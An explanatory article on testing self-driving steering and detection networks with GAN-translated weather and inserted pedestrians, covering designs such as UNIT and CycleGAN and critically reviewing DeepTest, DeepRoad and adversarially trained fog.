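# Testing driving models with GAN-generated road scenes and inserted pedestrians

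## How a generated image becomes a test of a driving model

Self-driving cars and many driver-assistance systems depend on neural networks that interpret camera images. Engineers test such a network, called the model under test, by looking for images on which its output is wrong. In one method, a second neural network changes the weather in a photograph of a road or adds a pedestrian, and the tester runs the model under test on the altered image. Since 2017, researchers have built many tests of this kind with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones.

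### Why dangerous scenes are scarce

A self-driving car is acceptable only if catastrophic failures are extremely rare, and rare events take a long time to observe. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) repeats a calculation by Koopman and Wagner. If a fleet of one million cars each drives for an hour a day, and one catastrophic failure every 1,000 days is acceptable, the target is one failure per billion hours. A manufacturer would have to drive several billion hours to show that its cars meet it.

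Recorded footage also captures a child running out between parked cars only by chance, and nobody can stage the scene with a real child. Even ordinary bad weather is scarce. For *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017) collected 86,165 street images of sun or daytime from driving videos, but only 6,044 of snow. In *Yes, we GAN*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019), most of them engineers at the car-parts supplier Valeo, judged it infeasible to collect every situation a car might meet and saw generated images as a promising way to fill the gaps.

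Altering a photograph also lets a tester isolate the effect of a single condition, such as rain, which more filming cannot do. Footage of a wet road differs from footage of a dry one in its traffic, its light and usually its location, so a tester who sees a model do worse in the rain can't tell whether the rain is the cause. If the tester adds rain to a photograph and nothing else changes, the rain must be the cause, though it is a large assumption that nothing else changes, as discussed below.

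### What the models under test put out

A steering model takes a frame from the front camera and returns one number, the angle of the steering wheel. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as car or person and a confidence score. A segmentation model assigns every pixel a class, such as road, pavement, sky or person. A lane detector returns the positions of the painted lines.

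A steering model is easy to score because the tester can subtract its angle from the one the human driver chose. Scoring an object detector requires a rule for when a predicted box matches a real object. The usual rule is based on intersection over union (IoU), the area that the detector's box and the true box share, divided by the area they cover together. Testers commonly count an object as found if the IoU is at least 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) uses these matches to give the detector a score from 0 to 1. For each class, the tester gradually lowers the confidence threshold and plots precision (the share of the detector's boxes that are right) against recall (the share of real objects that it finds). The area under that curve is the average precision for the class, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

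An average over classes can hide poor detection of pedestrians, so work on pedestrians often reports the miss rate instead, which is the share of people in the images that the detector fails to find. A detector that finds 42 of 50 people has a miss rate of 16%. The miss rate is meaningful only at a fixed rate of false detections, because a detector can lower its miss rate by drawing boxes everywhere.

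All of these scores are for single frames. A wrong steering angle on one frame may be corrected in the next, long before the car leaves its lane, and a pedestrian missed at 60 metres may be detected at 50. An error on a still image is evidence of a weakness in the network, but it doesn't show that the car would crash.

### The two-player training of a GAN

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), where they compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator G turns random noise z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and returns the probability that it is real. Both networks train on one quantity, V, which D's training raises and G's training lowers:

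min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image from the training set, and E is an average over many images. The left-hand term is high when D gives real images a probability near 1, and the right-hand term is high when D gives generated images a probability near 0.

In the training loop that Uřičář and colleagues describe, the program draws a batch of noise and a batch of real images and adjusts D's weights to raise V. It then draws fresh noise, adjusts G's weights to lower V, and repeats both steps. For example, if D gave real images 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, V would be ln 0.9 + ln 0.8, or about −0.33. As G improves, D's outputs move towards 0.5 for every image and V falls towards 2 × ln 0.5, or about −1.39, the equilibrium at which D distinguishes real images from generated ones no better than chance.

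The theoretical guarantee that the game reaches this equilibrium assumes that training can change the two functions directly, as Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) makes explicit. Real training changes network weights instead, and it can fail. The best-known failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of images. A rain generator with this fault would add nearly the same drizzle to every road, and a tester could mistake a thousand such images for a thorough test.

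*Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, points out that the discriminator works only during training. Afterwards the generator runs alone. Training has made its output look more like the real images as a set, but nothing in the finished system checks each picture a tester generates.

### Four designs for changing a street image

Image-to-image translation changes an image from one kind to another, such as day to night, while keeping its layout. The generator takes a photograph or a map of the scene as input instead of pure noise. Training would be easy with pairs of photographs showing the same street and the same cars in sun and in rain, but hardly any researchers have such pairs. They usually have a set of sunny images and an unrelated set of rainy ones.

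A generator trained only on a set of sunny images and an unpaired set of rainy ones could turn each sunny street into a convincing picture of a different street in the rain, and the discriminator would not penalize it. Liu and colleagues state the problem mathematically, as infinitely many ways of matching sunny images to rainy ones that are all consistent with the same two sets. Every design for unpaired images therefore adds a constraint that ties the output to its input.

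Liu and colleagues' design, UNIT, links the two kinds of image through a shared latent space. A latent code is a compact list of numbers that represents an image. UNIT has an encoder for each kind of image, which turns the image into a code, and a generator for each kind, which turns a code back into an image. To encourage corresponding sunny and rainy images to have the same code, the two encoders share the weights of their last layers, and the two generators share the weights of their first layers. UNIT translates a sunny image into a rainy one by passing the sunny encoder's code to the rainy generator. In one example, a sunny street with a car in front and trees behind becomes the same scene on a wet day, with the leaves a darker green.

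Liu and colleagues found the street translations realistic, but translation was harder when the output needed more detail than the input contained, as when turning night into day. When they translated computer-rendered streets into realistic ones, people came out worse than buildings, sky, road and cars, a drawback for testing pedestrian detection. They could measure accuracy only for satellite photographs translated into maps, because they had the correct maps for comparison. UNIT got 60% of pixels right to within a small colour difference.

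*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) presents CycleGAN, in which one generator, G, turns summer photographs into winter ones and another, F, turns winter into summer. Along with the losses from two discriminators, training penalises the average difference between a summer photograph x and its reconstruction F(G(x)), and does the same for winter photographs translated to summer and back. For example, if G turns a summer photograph of Yosemite into a winter view of the same valley and F cannot rebuild the original from it, the penalty rises. Zhu and colleagues trained this translator on only 1,273 summer and 854 winter photographs.

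The cycle penalty does not catch a mistake that F reverses on the way back, such as a swap of two labels. CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings when Zhu and colleagues used it to turn street photographs into maps of object classes. They also report that the method handles colour and texture well but changes of shape badly, and that it failed on a photograph of a person on horseback because its training images of horses contained no riders. A weather translator trained on streets without cyclists might similarly fail on a street with a cyclist.

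UNIT and CycleGAN give essentially one output per input, although the same street can look many ways in winter. *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduces MUNIT, which allows for this variety by splitting the latent code in two. A content code holds the scene's spatial structure, which both kinds of image share, and a style code holds how the scene is rendered, which is specific to one kind. To translate an image, MUNIT keeps its content code, draws a style code at random from a bell curve, and decodes the two together. Different style codes can therefore turn one summer street into winter streets with different amounts of snow. In a task that turned sketches into images of shoes, MUNIT scored 0.109 and UNIT 0.011 on a standard measure of how much the outputs for one input differ.

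This split suits testing because a tester can hold the scene fixed and vary the weather. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the style code as nuisance variation and the content code as carrying higher-level facts such as the image's label. That is the intended division, but Huang and colleagues define content as spatial structure, and their training objective has no term for road markings, so training determines whether a worn lane line is encoded as content or style.

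The remaining design, pix2pixHD, generates a street image from a segmentation map, which assigns a class to every pixel. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained it on street photographs paired with maps that annotators had labelled pixel by pixel. The input also includes the outlines of individual objects, so that adjacent parked cars do not merge. The output is a photorealistic image of 2048 × 1024 pixels that fits the map. The discriminator receives the map and image together, so a convincing image of the wrong scene still counts as a fake. A tester can draw the outline of a person on the map's road area, and the generator renders a person there.

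### The problem of the expected answer

To test a driving model, testers need to know what output it should give. In software testing, the source of that expected output is called an oracle. Recorded driving can supply the driver's steering angle or boxes drawn by annotators. Generated images don't come with an expected output, and labelling thousands of them by hand would undo most of what generating them saves.

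Metamorphic testing avoids the need to label each new input. The tester alters an existing input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. The simplest rule is that the output should not change. Rain does not alter the shape of a road, so a steering model should return nearly the same angle for an image of a street and for its rainy translation. DeepTest and the GAN-based DeepRoad applied this rule to steering models.

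In an invented example, a road curves gently to the right, and the model returns a steering angle of 8 degrees to the right for a sunny photograph. The tester has chosen to tolerate a difference of up to 5 degrees. For a snowy translation of the photograph, the model returns 6.5 degrees to the right, so it passes with a difference of 1.5 degrees. For a rainy translation, it returns 4 degrees to the left. The difference is 12 degrees, so the tester records an apparent failure without knowing the perfect angle.

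The result depends on the tolerance the tester chooses. If it had been 15 degrees, the model would not have failed. A model that returned 4 degrees to the left on all three images would pass even though it would steer off the bend every time, because the rule only compares the model's outputs with each other. The rule also has to suit the output being tested. It is plausible that the steering angle should stay the same in snow, but speed should not, since a sensible driver slows down.

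When a tester adds a pedestrian to an image, the expected answer should change by a known amount. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector finds two cars and no people in a street image. The tester paints in a person who fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, so the expected answer is now two cars plus one person in that box. The detector returns a person's box of the right size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6, and the person counts as found. If the tester repeats this with 200 images and the detector misses the inserted person in 30 of them, its miss rate on inserted people is 15%.

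The 15% miss rate needs to be compared with the detector's miss rate on real people of the same size in similar light. If that is 14%, the insertions have revealed very little that ordinary test data would not. The rule carries over easily to a segmentation model, which should label the area inside the inserted outline "person" and keep its other labels unchanged. The rule is much weaker for a steering model. Its output should change if the person is in the lane and stay the same if they are on the pavement, but the image doesn't determine whether the car should swerve by 10 degrees or brake in a straight line.

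### Pixel noise and plausible weather

Research on adversarial examples, inputs made to cause an error, began with changes that people cannot see. The attacker uses the model's gradients to choose the direction in which to change each pixel, and limits each change to, say, 8 brightness levels out of 255. These small changes are enough to alter the model's answer. Fog and rain do not produce such patterns, so these failures matter mainly if somebody can tamper with the camera's data. Attacks on physical objects are closer to real road conditions. For example, Concas and colleagues describe stickers on a road sign that cause a perception system to misread or overlook it.

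A realistic adversarial image causes a driving model to make an error through a change that could occur on a road, such as fog or dusk. If a model fails in ordinary fog, every car running it in fog has the same problem at once, even without an attacker. GANs are well suited to making such images. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review, describes generators trained to produce images that cause errors while a discriminator keeps them looking normal.

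Pixel noise does have one advantage. The altered image looks the same as the original to any human, so the right answer is indisputably the same too. This is no longer certain when the change is large enough to see.

### Valid images, false alarms and confirmed failures

A test image is valid only if a real camera could have taken it and its expected answer is correct. If the model's output looks wrong on an invalid image, the apparent failure is a false alarm, caused by the image and not by a fault in the model.

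A generated image needs more than realism to be a valid test. Suppose a sunny photograph shows a dashed white line down the middle of the road, and its translation into winter hides the line under snow. The winter image may look flawless, since snow often hides lines on real roads. But if a tester reuses the sunny image's label, a lane detector that correctly reports no line will be marked wrong. The same image may be valid for testing a steering model, because the road still bends as it did. Realism scores can't establish validity on their own because they measure only the image, and validity also depends on the task being tested.

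A GAN can erase a line because the discriminator learns what wintry images look like, and many of them have no visible markings. The cycle penalty should discourage this, since F has to restore the line, but only weakly. In an image of 640 × 480 pixels, a faint line of 1,500 pixels makes up about half a percent of the area over which the penalty is averaged. G can also satisfy the penalty by keeping a trace of the line too weak for a person to notice. Other errors are possible too, such as adding a streak that looks like a marking or turning a distant pedestrian into a post.

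One automatic check is to run a segmentation model on the generated image and compare its output with the intended scene. Wang and colleagues did this for pix2pixHD, though to measure image quality, not to screen tests. The segmentation model assigned the intended class to 83.78% of pixels in their generated streets, against 84.29% in the real photographs. Mean IoU, which counts each class equally however few pixels it fills, fell further, from 0.686 for the photographs to 0.639 for the generated images. One would expect this pattern if the loss was greatest for small or rare things, which are often the ones that matter in safety testing. The check is also partly circular, because it uses one perception network to approve images for testing another, and both may make the same mistakes.

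The stronger remedy is to confirm a failure found on a generated image by reproducing it on real images of the same situation. For the invented steering model, the tester would film right-hand bends in real rain and check whether the model turns left there too. This requires some of the filming that the method was meant to avoid, but far less of it, because the tester now knows what to look for. An unconfirmed failure is still worth investigating, but it can't be used to estimate how often the model would fail in real rain.

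### GANs beside diffusion and language models

GANs are no longer the most common generative models in this field. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 studies. Large language models appeared in 33 of them (36%), diffusion models in 28 (31%) and GANs in 16 (18%), with some studies combining two kinds. Diffusion models make an image by removing noise step by step. Of the 91 studies, 77 date from 2023 or later, and language and diffusion models account for most of that growth. None of the earlier studies used either. The main literature search ended in May 2025, so the GAN share has probably shrunk since.

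The shares are not directly comparable, though, because a language model in these studies typically writes a traffic situation for a simulator to run rather than altering a photograph. Many of the GANs didn't produce photographs either, but generated the paths of cars cutting in on a motorway or the body poses of a person crossing. The most direct replacements for CycleGAN and pix2pixHD are image-generating diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which can follow a written instruction or a sketched outline. Of the 91 studies, 67 address the driving system in general, and only a handful focus on the perception module or object detection.

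Images from better generators still need to be checked. The survey includes WEDGE, a dataset of road scenes in 16 kinds of weather. Its makers generated the scenes with the image model DALL-E 2, using prompts that named the objects, the place and the weather. According to Song and colleagues, WEDGE's makers then went through the images by hand to correct errors and mismatches.

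## Rain and snow on real driving footage: DeepRoad

Testers used ordinary image filters to change the weather in driving footage before they used GANs. DeepRoad, which its makers present as the first GAN-based metamorphic test of driving models, was developed in response to a criticism of DeepTest, a filter-based tool.

### DeepTest's filters and the case against them

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest and tried it on three steering models from a competition that the online-education company Udacity held in 2016. Entrants had to predict a human driver's steering angle from the car's camera images. The three models, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, had finished second, third and sixth. DeepTest altered frames in nine ways, including shifts, rotations, blur and changes of brightness. It added fog or rain with a combination of Adobe Photoshop filters.

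For the expected answer, DeepTest used the angle that the human driver had chosen on the original frame. It reported an error whenever

(human's angle − model's angle on the altered frame)² > λ × MSE

where MSE is the model's mean squared error on unaltered frames and λ sets the tolerance. A model that is already inaccurate on clean footage therefore gets more leeway. At λ = 5 the three models together made 4,448 errors in fog and 741 in rain. At λ = 10 the fog count was still 2,801, but the rain count had dropped to 63. The errors were also very unevenly spread. At λ = 5, Rambo made 4,112 of the fog errors and Chauffeur made 650 of the rain errors.

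Tian and colleagues checked the errors by hand and found 130 false alarms, in which the model's angle was safe, among 6,339 reports across all the alterations. They also retrained Epoch on some of the foggy and rainy frames, and its error on the remaining foggy ones fell from 0.18 to 0.10. Epoch had evidently learned to handle the filter, which may or may not help it in real fog. They acknowledge that their images may not match anything a camera would record.

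In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected mainly that DeepTest's weather effects looked unrealistic. To them, its fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and its rain like lines drawn over a dry scene, whereas real rain wets the glass and blurs the view. If a model steers wrongly on such an image, they argued, it is hard to tell whether the model or the test is at fault. Filters also could not produce snow, which changes the texture of the road and the trees. In a longer version, presented at the software-engineering conference ASE in September 2018, they added that DeepTest's fog, unlike real fog, did not thicken with distance.

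### How DeepRoad makes and scores its images

DeepRoad replaces the filters with UNIT, the translator that links sunny and rainy images through a shared latent code. To train it, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames from a 29-minute YouTube video of heavy snow and 1,000 from a 69-minute video of heavy rain. They skipped nearly identical consecutive frames and removed rain frames by hand if wipers crossed the windscreen. They took the sunny images from Udacity's footage, and cropped and shrank all the images to 320 × 240 pixels.

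The trained UNIT then translated two sunny episodes of Udacity highway driving, one of 15,212 frames and one of 5,614. DeepRoad gave each model under test the original frame i and its translation τ(i), and counted the frames on which the two predicted angles differed by more than a bound ε:

IB(DNN, I) = Σ f(|DNN(i) − DNN(τ(i))| > ε), summed over all frames i in I

IB is the number of inconsistent behaviours, I is the set of original frames, and DNN(i) is the model's steering angle on frame i. The function f equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

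Unlike DeepTest's rule, this formula does not use the human driver's angle, so it counts a frame as inconsistent even if the model was wrong in the sun and right in the rain.

Another difficulty is that DeepRoad used one video for each kind of weather. According to its title, the snow video was filmed at seven o'clock on a January morning, so UNIT could learn that morning's light and the look of that road and camera along with the snow. Zhang and colleagues approvingly cite a translated snow frame with a fairly dark sky and light on the road in front of the car. If the darkness came from the snow video, the test changed the time of day as well as the weather.

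### The counts for three models

Zhang and colleagues tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman, three Udacity models whose trained weights were public. Autumn first computes optical flow, the apparent movement of each part of the image between frames, and passes it to a convolutional network, the standard type for images. Chauffeur extracts features from each frame, then predicts the steering angle from the last 100 frames with a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next. Rwightman's design is unpublished, but the test requires only the model's outputs.

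| Weather | Model | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman was the most consistent model at every bound, although Autumn and Chauffeur had ranked above it in the competition. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepRoad can reveal differences in robustness that do not show up on sunny test footage. Most of the inconsistencies for Chauffeur and Rwightman were moderate. When the bound rose from 10° to 40°, Chauffeur's count fell by 87% in snow and 90% in rain, and Rwightman's count in rain fell to zero.

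The table can't show whether snow is harder than rain, because Zhang and colleagues do not state the total number of frames tested for each count. Autumn's snow count exceeds 5,614, the number of frames in the shorter episode, so the snow test must have included the longer one. Autumn's rain count would be 94% of the frames if the rain test used only the shorter episode, or 25% if it used both.

It is also unclear how large an error 10° is. Haq and colleagues re-ran several of the competition models on the original sunny frames for *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). Udacity's data give steering as a number from −1 to 1. Haq and colleagues followed Tian and colleagues in taking 1 to mean 25°, but found no explicit statement of the unit. On that scale, angles above about 3° in the 5,614-frame episode indicate real bends, so a model could keep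 its wheels straight through a gentle bend in the snow and stay within a 10° bound. If the degrees instead measure the rotation of the steering wheel, which turns much further than the front wheels, 10° is a small correction.

### Why Autumn may have broken down

Autumn's rain count is 5,279 at all four bounds, so whenever its steering angle changed by more than 10°, it changed by more than 40°. On the 25° scale, a 40° change is a swing from, say, 20° left to 20° right. This looks more like a complete breakdown, perhaps with the output stuck near one extreme, than difficulty with some wet bends, which would produce a range of errors, as Chauffeur did. Autumn was accurate on clean footage, where Haq and colleagues measured a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.049, or about 1.2° on the same scale, against 0.092 for Chauffeur.

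Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn failed because it is a plain convolutional network that makes no use of earlier frames. That is hard to reconcile with the optical-flow input they describe in the same paper. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (Oinar and Kim, 2022), a study of the competition's entries, reports that Autumn's network receives a weighted average of several previous flow images. The network therefore does have some information from earlier frames, but only about movement.

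Another possible explanation is flicker between frames. UNIT translates each frame separately, and nothing in its training makes the snow or reflections in one frame match those in the next. A patch of slush could appear beside the lane in one frame and be gone in the next, a twentieth of a second later. Each frame might look fine by itself, but the video would flicker. An optical-flow calculation would treat the flicker as movement, and Autumn would steer by it.

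No published experiment shows that flicker caused the breakdown. Flicker is a plausible cause partly because Oinar and Kim consider optical flow unreliable as the only input, since a bump that shakes the camera can look like a change of direction. But real rain might disrupt Autumn too. *Optical Flow based Visual Potential Field for Autonomous Driving* (2020) compares optical flow in clear and rainy simulated scenes. The rain made the road look wet and disturbed the flow, which affected the vehicle's path. If Autumn failed for the same reason, DeepRoad found a real weakness.

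DeepTest's results are inconclusive. Rambo also depends on change over time, since it works on the differences between consecutive frames. It made nearly all the fog errors but only 27 of the 741 rain errors, so a model of this kind does not break down under every artificial weather effect.

Zhang and colleagues already had an hour of continuous video of real rain that they could have used for a rough check. The video has no recorded steering angles, but a complete breakdown would be visible without them. If Autumn gave steady, moderate angles on the video, the translation would be the more likely cause of its errors on the translated images. Extreme angles would be harder to interpret, because the camera and the road were also new to the model.

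### Realism, real weather and the right angle

DeepRoad was meant to remove doubt about whether the model or the image is at fault, so it needs evidence that its images are valid. Zhang and colleagues offer only a visual comparison, printing translated frames near stills from the YouTube videos for readers to judge. In the ASE version, they admit they lack a good standard for realism. They considered the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, but cite work showing that it compares generators poorly. They also warn that trees or cars may disappear in translation. A missing tree probably matters little to a steering model, but if UNIT can remove a tree, it might also remove the edge of the road.

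Some evidence suggests that people can see defects in UNIT's street images. *GANtruth* (2018) adds constraints to UNIT that preserve the depth of the scene and the class of each object. Both versions were used to make computer-rendered streets look realistic, and people who compared the results in pairs preferred the constrained version about 70% of the time. DeepRoad used UNIT without these constraints, although its task of turning sun into snow was different.

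Even a small share of invalid images can distort a count of failures, because models are more likely to go wrong on them. *DILLEMA* (2025), which alters images with diffusion and language models, measured this effect for an image classifier. Human judges found that only 1 of 300 randomly chosen images (0.3%) no longer showed what its label said, compared with 17.3% of the images that the classifier got wrong. DeepRoad's counts consist entirely of apparent failures, and nobody has checked what share of them are false alarms.

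None of them is a confirmed failure, either. The Udacity episodes are all sunny and the YouTube videos have no steering data, so Zhang and colleagues had no steering records from real drives in snow or rain to compare with the models' angles.

DeepRoad also assumes that the right steering angle in snow is roughly the right angle in sun. This is open to question, because a careful driver on snow may follow the tracks of the car in front or keep away from a drift at the roadside. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that the best angle for a new scene is generally unknown, and that even if it were known, deciding in advance how large a difference counts as an error would be hard. They prefer to check whether a series of predictions ends in a crash or takes the car off the road.

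This objection is strongest for small differences. Careful driving can't explain a swing from 20° left to 20° right on a highway. Haq and colleagues compared models' errors on recorded images with how the same models drove in a simulator, using more than 700 scenarios in all. Every large prediction error on recorded images corresponded to a severe departure from the lane in the simulator. Small errors often accumulated into departures that the single-frame test had missed. If DeepRoad's images are valid, Chauffeur's 653 changes of more than 40° in snow deserve attention, but Rwightman's low counts don't show that it would stay in its lane.

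### What the input-validation step checks

The ASE version adds a second component, which Zhang and colleagues call input validation. It is meant to run in the car and hand control to the driver when the camera image is too unlike the images on which the steering model trained. It works in four steps:

1. VGGNet, a network already trained to recognise objects, converts each image into features that describe its content and its style, meaning textures and similar patterns.
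2. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, compresses these features to three numbers, so that each image becomes a point in space.
3. The program measures the distance from the new image to 600 randomly chosen training images and averages the 100 shortest distances.
4. If the average exceeds a threshold, the program rejects the image.

At a threshold of 2.5, the program rejected all of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. When Zhang and colleagues left out the VGGNet features, the groups did not separate.

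Despite its name, this step does not check whether DeepRoad's generated images are valid tests. Zhang and colleagues deliberately ran it only on real images, taking the rain and snow from the YouTube videos. The step also measures similarity to sunny training footage, so it should reject even a realistic picture of snow. Checking realism would have required measuring how similar the generated snow images were to real ones. The step does not check the expected angle either.

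DeepRoad's success at recognising bad weather is also uncertain. The sunny test images came from the same dataset as the training images, while all the rain and snow images came from YouTube videos. The program may have detected differences in camera and road as well as weather. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on sunny YouTube videos, which would have been a useful control.

### What later researchers found

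Stocco and colleagues gave the validator a harder test. They found no open-source version, so they wrote their own from the published description and trained it on 3,000 images instead of 600. They trained three steering models in sunny conditions in Udacity's driving simulator, then ran 72 simulations, most of which gradually introduced rain, snow, fog or darkness. The validator had to raise an alarm several seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The simulated camera and tracks stayed the same, so the validator could not succeed by recognising a different video.

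DeepRoad's validator gave a warning in 172 of 526 cases (33%). The best method Stocco and colleagues tried, an autoencoder, gave one in 405 (77%). An autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct familiar images and reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. False-alarm rates were similar, at about 10% for the validator and 12% for the autoencoder, and the autoencoder was about fifteen times faster. Stocco and colleagues were comparing a rival's method with their own in a simulator, but the gap in warnings is wide.

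Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the snow and rain counts, but later researchers have extended the approach. Song and colleagues describe a GAN-based framework by Pan and colleagues that adds fog of varying density and direction to driving scenes, again on the assumption that the steering angle should stay the same.

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) added a check on generated images that DeepRoad lacked. Human assessors compared original and altered images and judged whether the road still had the same shape and turned the same way. They saw 36 pairs for each of three alteration methods. The study then compared an automatic validator with the assessors' judgements. The validator wrongly accepted 3% of the altered images and wrongly discarded 18% of the valid ones. Discarding valid images is a much less serious error for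 a tester who can easily generate more.

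## Generators trained to mislead the model under test

DeepRoad's translator learned what snow and rain look like without using a steering model, so whether a translated frame caused an error was partly luck. A tester can instead include the model under test in the generator's training and push the generator towards images that the model handles badly. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) did this with fog in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*.

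They started from CycleGAN, which also trains a second generator to turn each altered image back into the original. They tested two open-source steering networks, AutoPilot by the programmer Sully Chen and Comma AI from the company of that name. AutoPilot is unrelated to Tesla's driver-assistance system.

### Steering error in the generator's loss

A generator's loss is the quantity that its training lowers. Machiraju and Balasubramanian combined CycleGAN's usual loss with a term for steering error:

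total = (1 − α) × CycleGAN loss + α × (θ − change in angle)

The change in angle is the distance, in radians, that the steering model's output moves when fog covers the scene. It has a minus sign, so a larger change lowers the total. The weight α, set to 0.2, divides the influence between the two parts, and θ is a constant, set to 0.5 radians (about 29°). One step of training goes as follows:

1. The generator adds fog to a clear photograph.
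2. The program calculates CycleGAN's usual loss for the result.
3. The steering model predicts an angle with and without the fog, and the program takes the difference.
4. The program adjusts the generator's weights to lower the total. The steering model's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one version of the fog has a CycleGAN loss of 2.0 and moves the steering by 0.3 radians, giving a total loss of 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.64. A second version looks slightly worse, with a CycleGAN loss of 2.1, but moves the steering by 1 radian, giving a total of 0.8 × 2.1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.58. Training favours the second, less convincing fog because its total is lower.

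One more radian of steering error counts as much as α/(1 − α) units of CycleGAN loss, which is 0.25 units at α = 0.2, 1 unit at 0.5 and 4 units at 0.8. Steering error and CycleGAN loss are in different units, so α = 0.2 doesn't mean that the images are 80% realistic. A suitable value has to be found by trial and error.

The method needs more access to the model under test than DeepRoad, which uses only the model's outputs. The program has to trace the steering error back through the steering network to calculate how each pixel of fog should change. The tester also needs a new generator for each model, whereas DeepRoad used the same translated frames for three. The suggested CycleGAN settings in the code released with *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* are 600 passes through the training images on four graphics processors. The code can also add the steering term to DistanceGAN, another unpaired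 translator, which is trained to keep images that differ greatly before translation equally different afterwards.

### Why θ has no effect as printed

The constant θ looks like a target, as if the generator should aim for a steering error of half a radian and then stop. The printed formula doesn't work that way. Training follows the gradient, the rate at which the total changes as each of the generator's weights changes:

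gradient of total = (1 − α) × gradient of CycleGAN loss − α × gradient of change in angle

A constant has a gradient of zero, so θ drops out of the gradient. Raising θ from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the total for every image but does not change the generator's updates.

To make θ a target, the program would have to clip the steering term at zero, replacing θ − change in angle with max(0, θ − change in angle). The term would then give no reward for increasing the error beyond half a radian. The reported results suggest that the program did not clip the term. When Machiraju and Balasubramanian tried θ = 0, the loss became "highly negative", which a clipped term could not have caused. Their fog also produced deviations of more than 1.8 radians, well beyond that half radian.

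Without clipping, any difference between training runs with different values of θ must come from chance or from something in the code that the formula omits. The steering term also keeps rewarding larger errors, no matter how large they already are. Only the CycleGAN loss counteracts this, so image quality depends heavily on α.

### Task-perceptual similarity

Limits on pixel noise do not work for fog, which turns much of the frame pale grey. Machiraju and Balasubramanian therefore propose task-perceptual similarity, under which two images are similar if a person doing the task would respond to both in the same way. For steering, a foggy image is adversarial if a person would still turn the wheel by the same amount as in clear weather but the model would not.

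This definition depends on the task, as the validity of a test image does. A clear street and its foggy version may be similar for steering, because the driver can still see the lane for 30 metres, but not for pedestrian detection if the fog hides someone standing 80 metres away.

DeepRoad assumes that the correct steering angle stays the same after image translation. Under task-perceptual similarity, this becomes the claim that people would steer at the same angle in both versions of a scene. An experimenter could check this directly by showing drivers the clear and foggy versions separately, asking them to set a steering wheel for each, and discarding the pairs on which their angles differ.

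The generator's loss does not test whether a person would still steer the same way. It uses CycleGAN's loss as a proxy, which measures resemblance to foggy photographs and whether the clear image can be recovered. Real fog is sometimes thick enough to hide a bend, so training on such photographs does not teach the discriminator to penalise a generated image that hides one. The cycle penalty is only a weak safeguard, as it is for lane markings, and the steering term favours hiding the bend if that confuses the model. The resulting image could look like real fog and still fail the definition, since a person who cannot see the bend would not steer as before.

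### Larger errors and worse images

The specially trained fog added 1.09 radians (about 62°) of deviation for AutoPilot and 0.76 radians (about 44°) for Comma AI, compared with fog from an ordinary CycleGAN. Both kinds of fog come from the same sort of translator and share many of its defects, so the added deviation is mostly due to the steering term. These figures don't measure the steering error that fog causes relative to clear air.

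A car's front wheels cannot turn nearly as far as 1.8 radians, so the figures presumably refer to the steering wheel. If the front wheels turn 1° for every 15° of steering wheel, a 62° error turns them by about 4°. With 2.7 metres between the axles, the car would follow a curve with a radius of about 37 metres. If the error lasted one second at 50 km/h, the car would move about 2.6 metres sideways, enough to leave most lanes.

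Machiraju and Balasubramanian also tried higher values of α, and the images got worse. This follows from the loss, which makes the method an ordinary CycleGAN at α = 0 but doesn't require the output to look like a road at α = 1. They acknowledge that a blank image could also make the steering deviate, so a large deviation is weak evidence of a fault in the driving model unless someone has checked the image that caused it.

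Ten people judged whether the fog was real enough in images made at the chosen setting, and about 48% of their verdicts were that it was. Roughly half of the verdicts therefore went against the fog. A score near 50% would mean that people could not tell the difference if the test had asked them to pick the real photograph from a pair. Ten people is also a small sample, and realism differs from task-perceptual similarity, which depends on how the judges would have steered.

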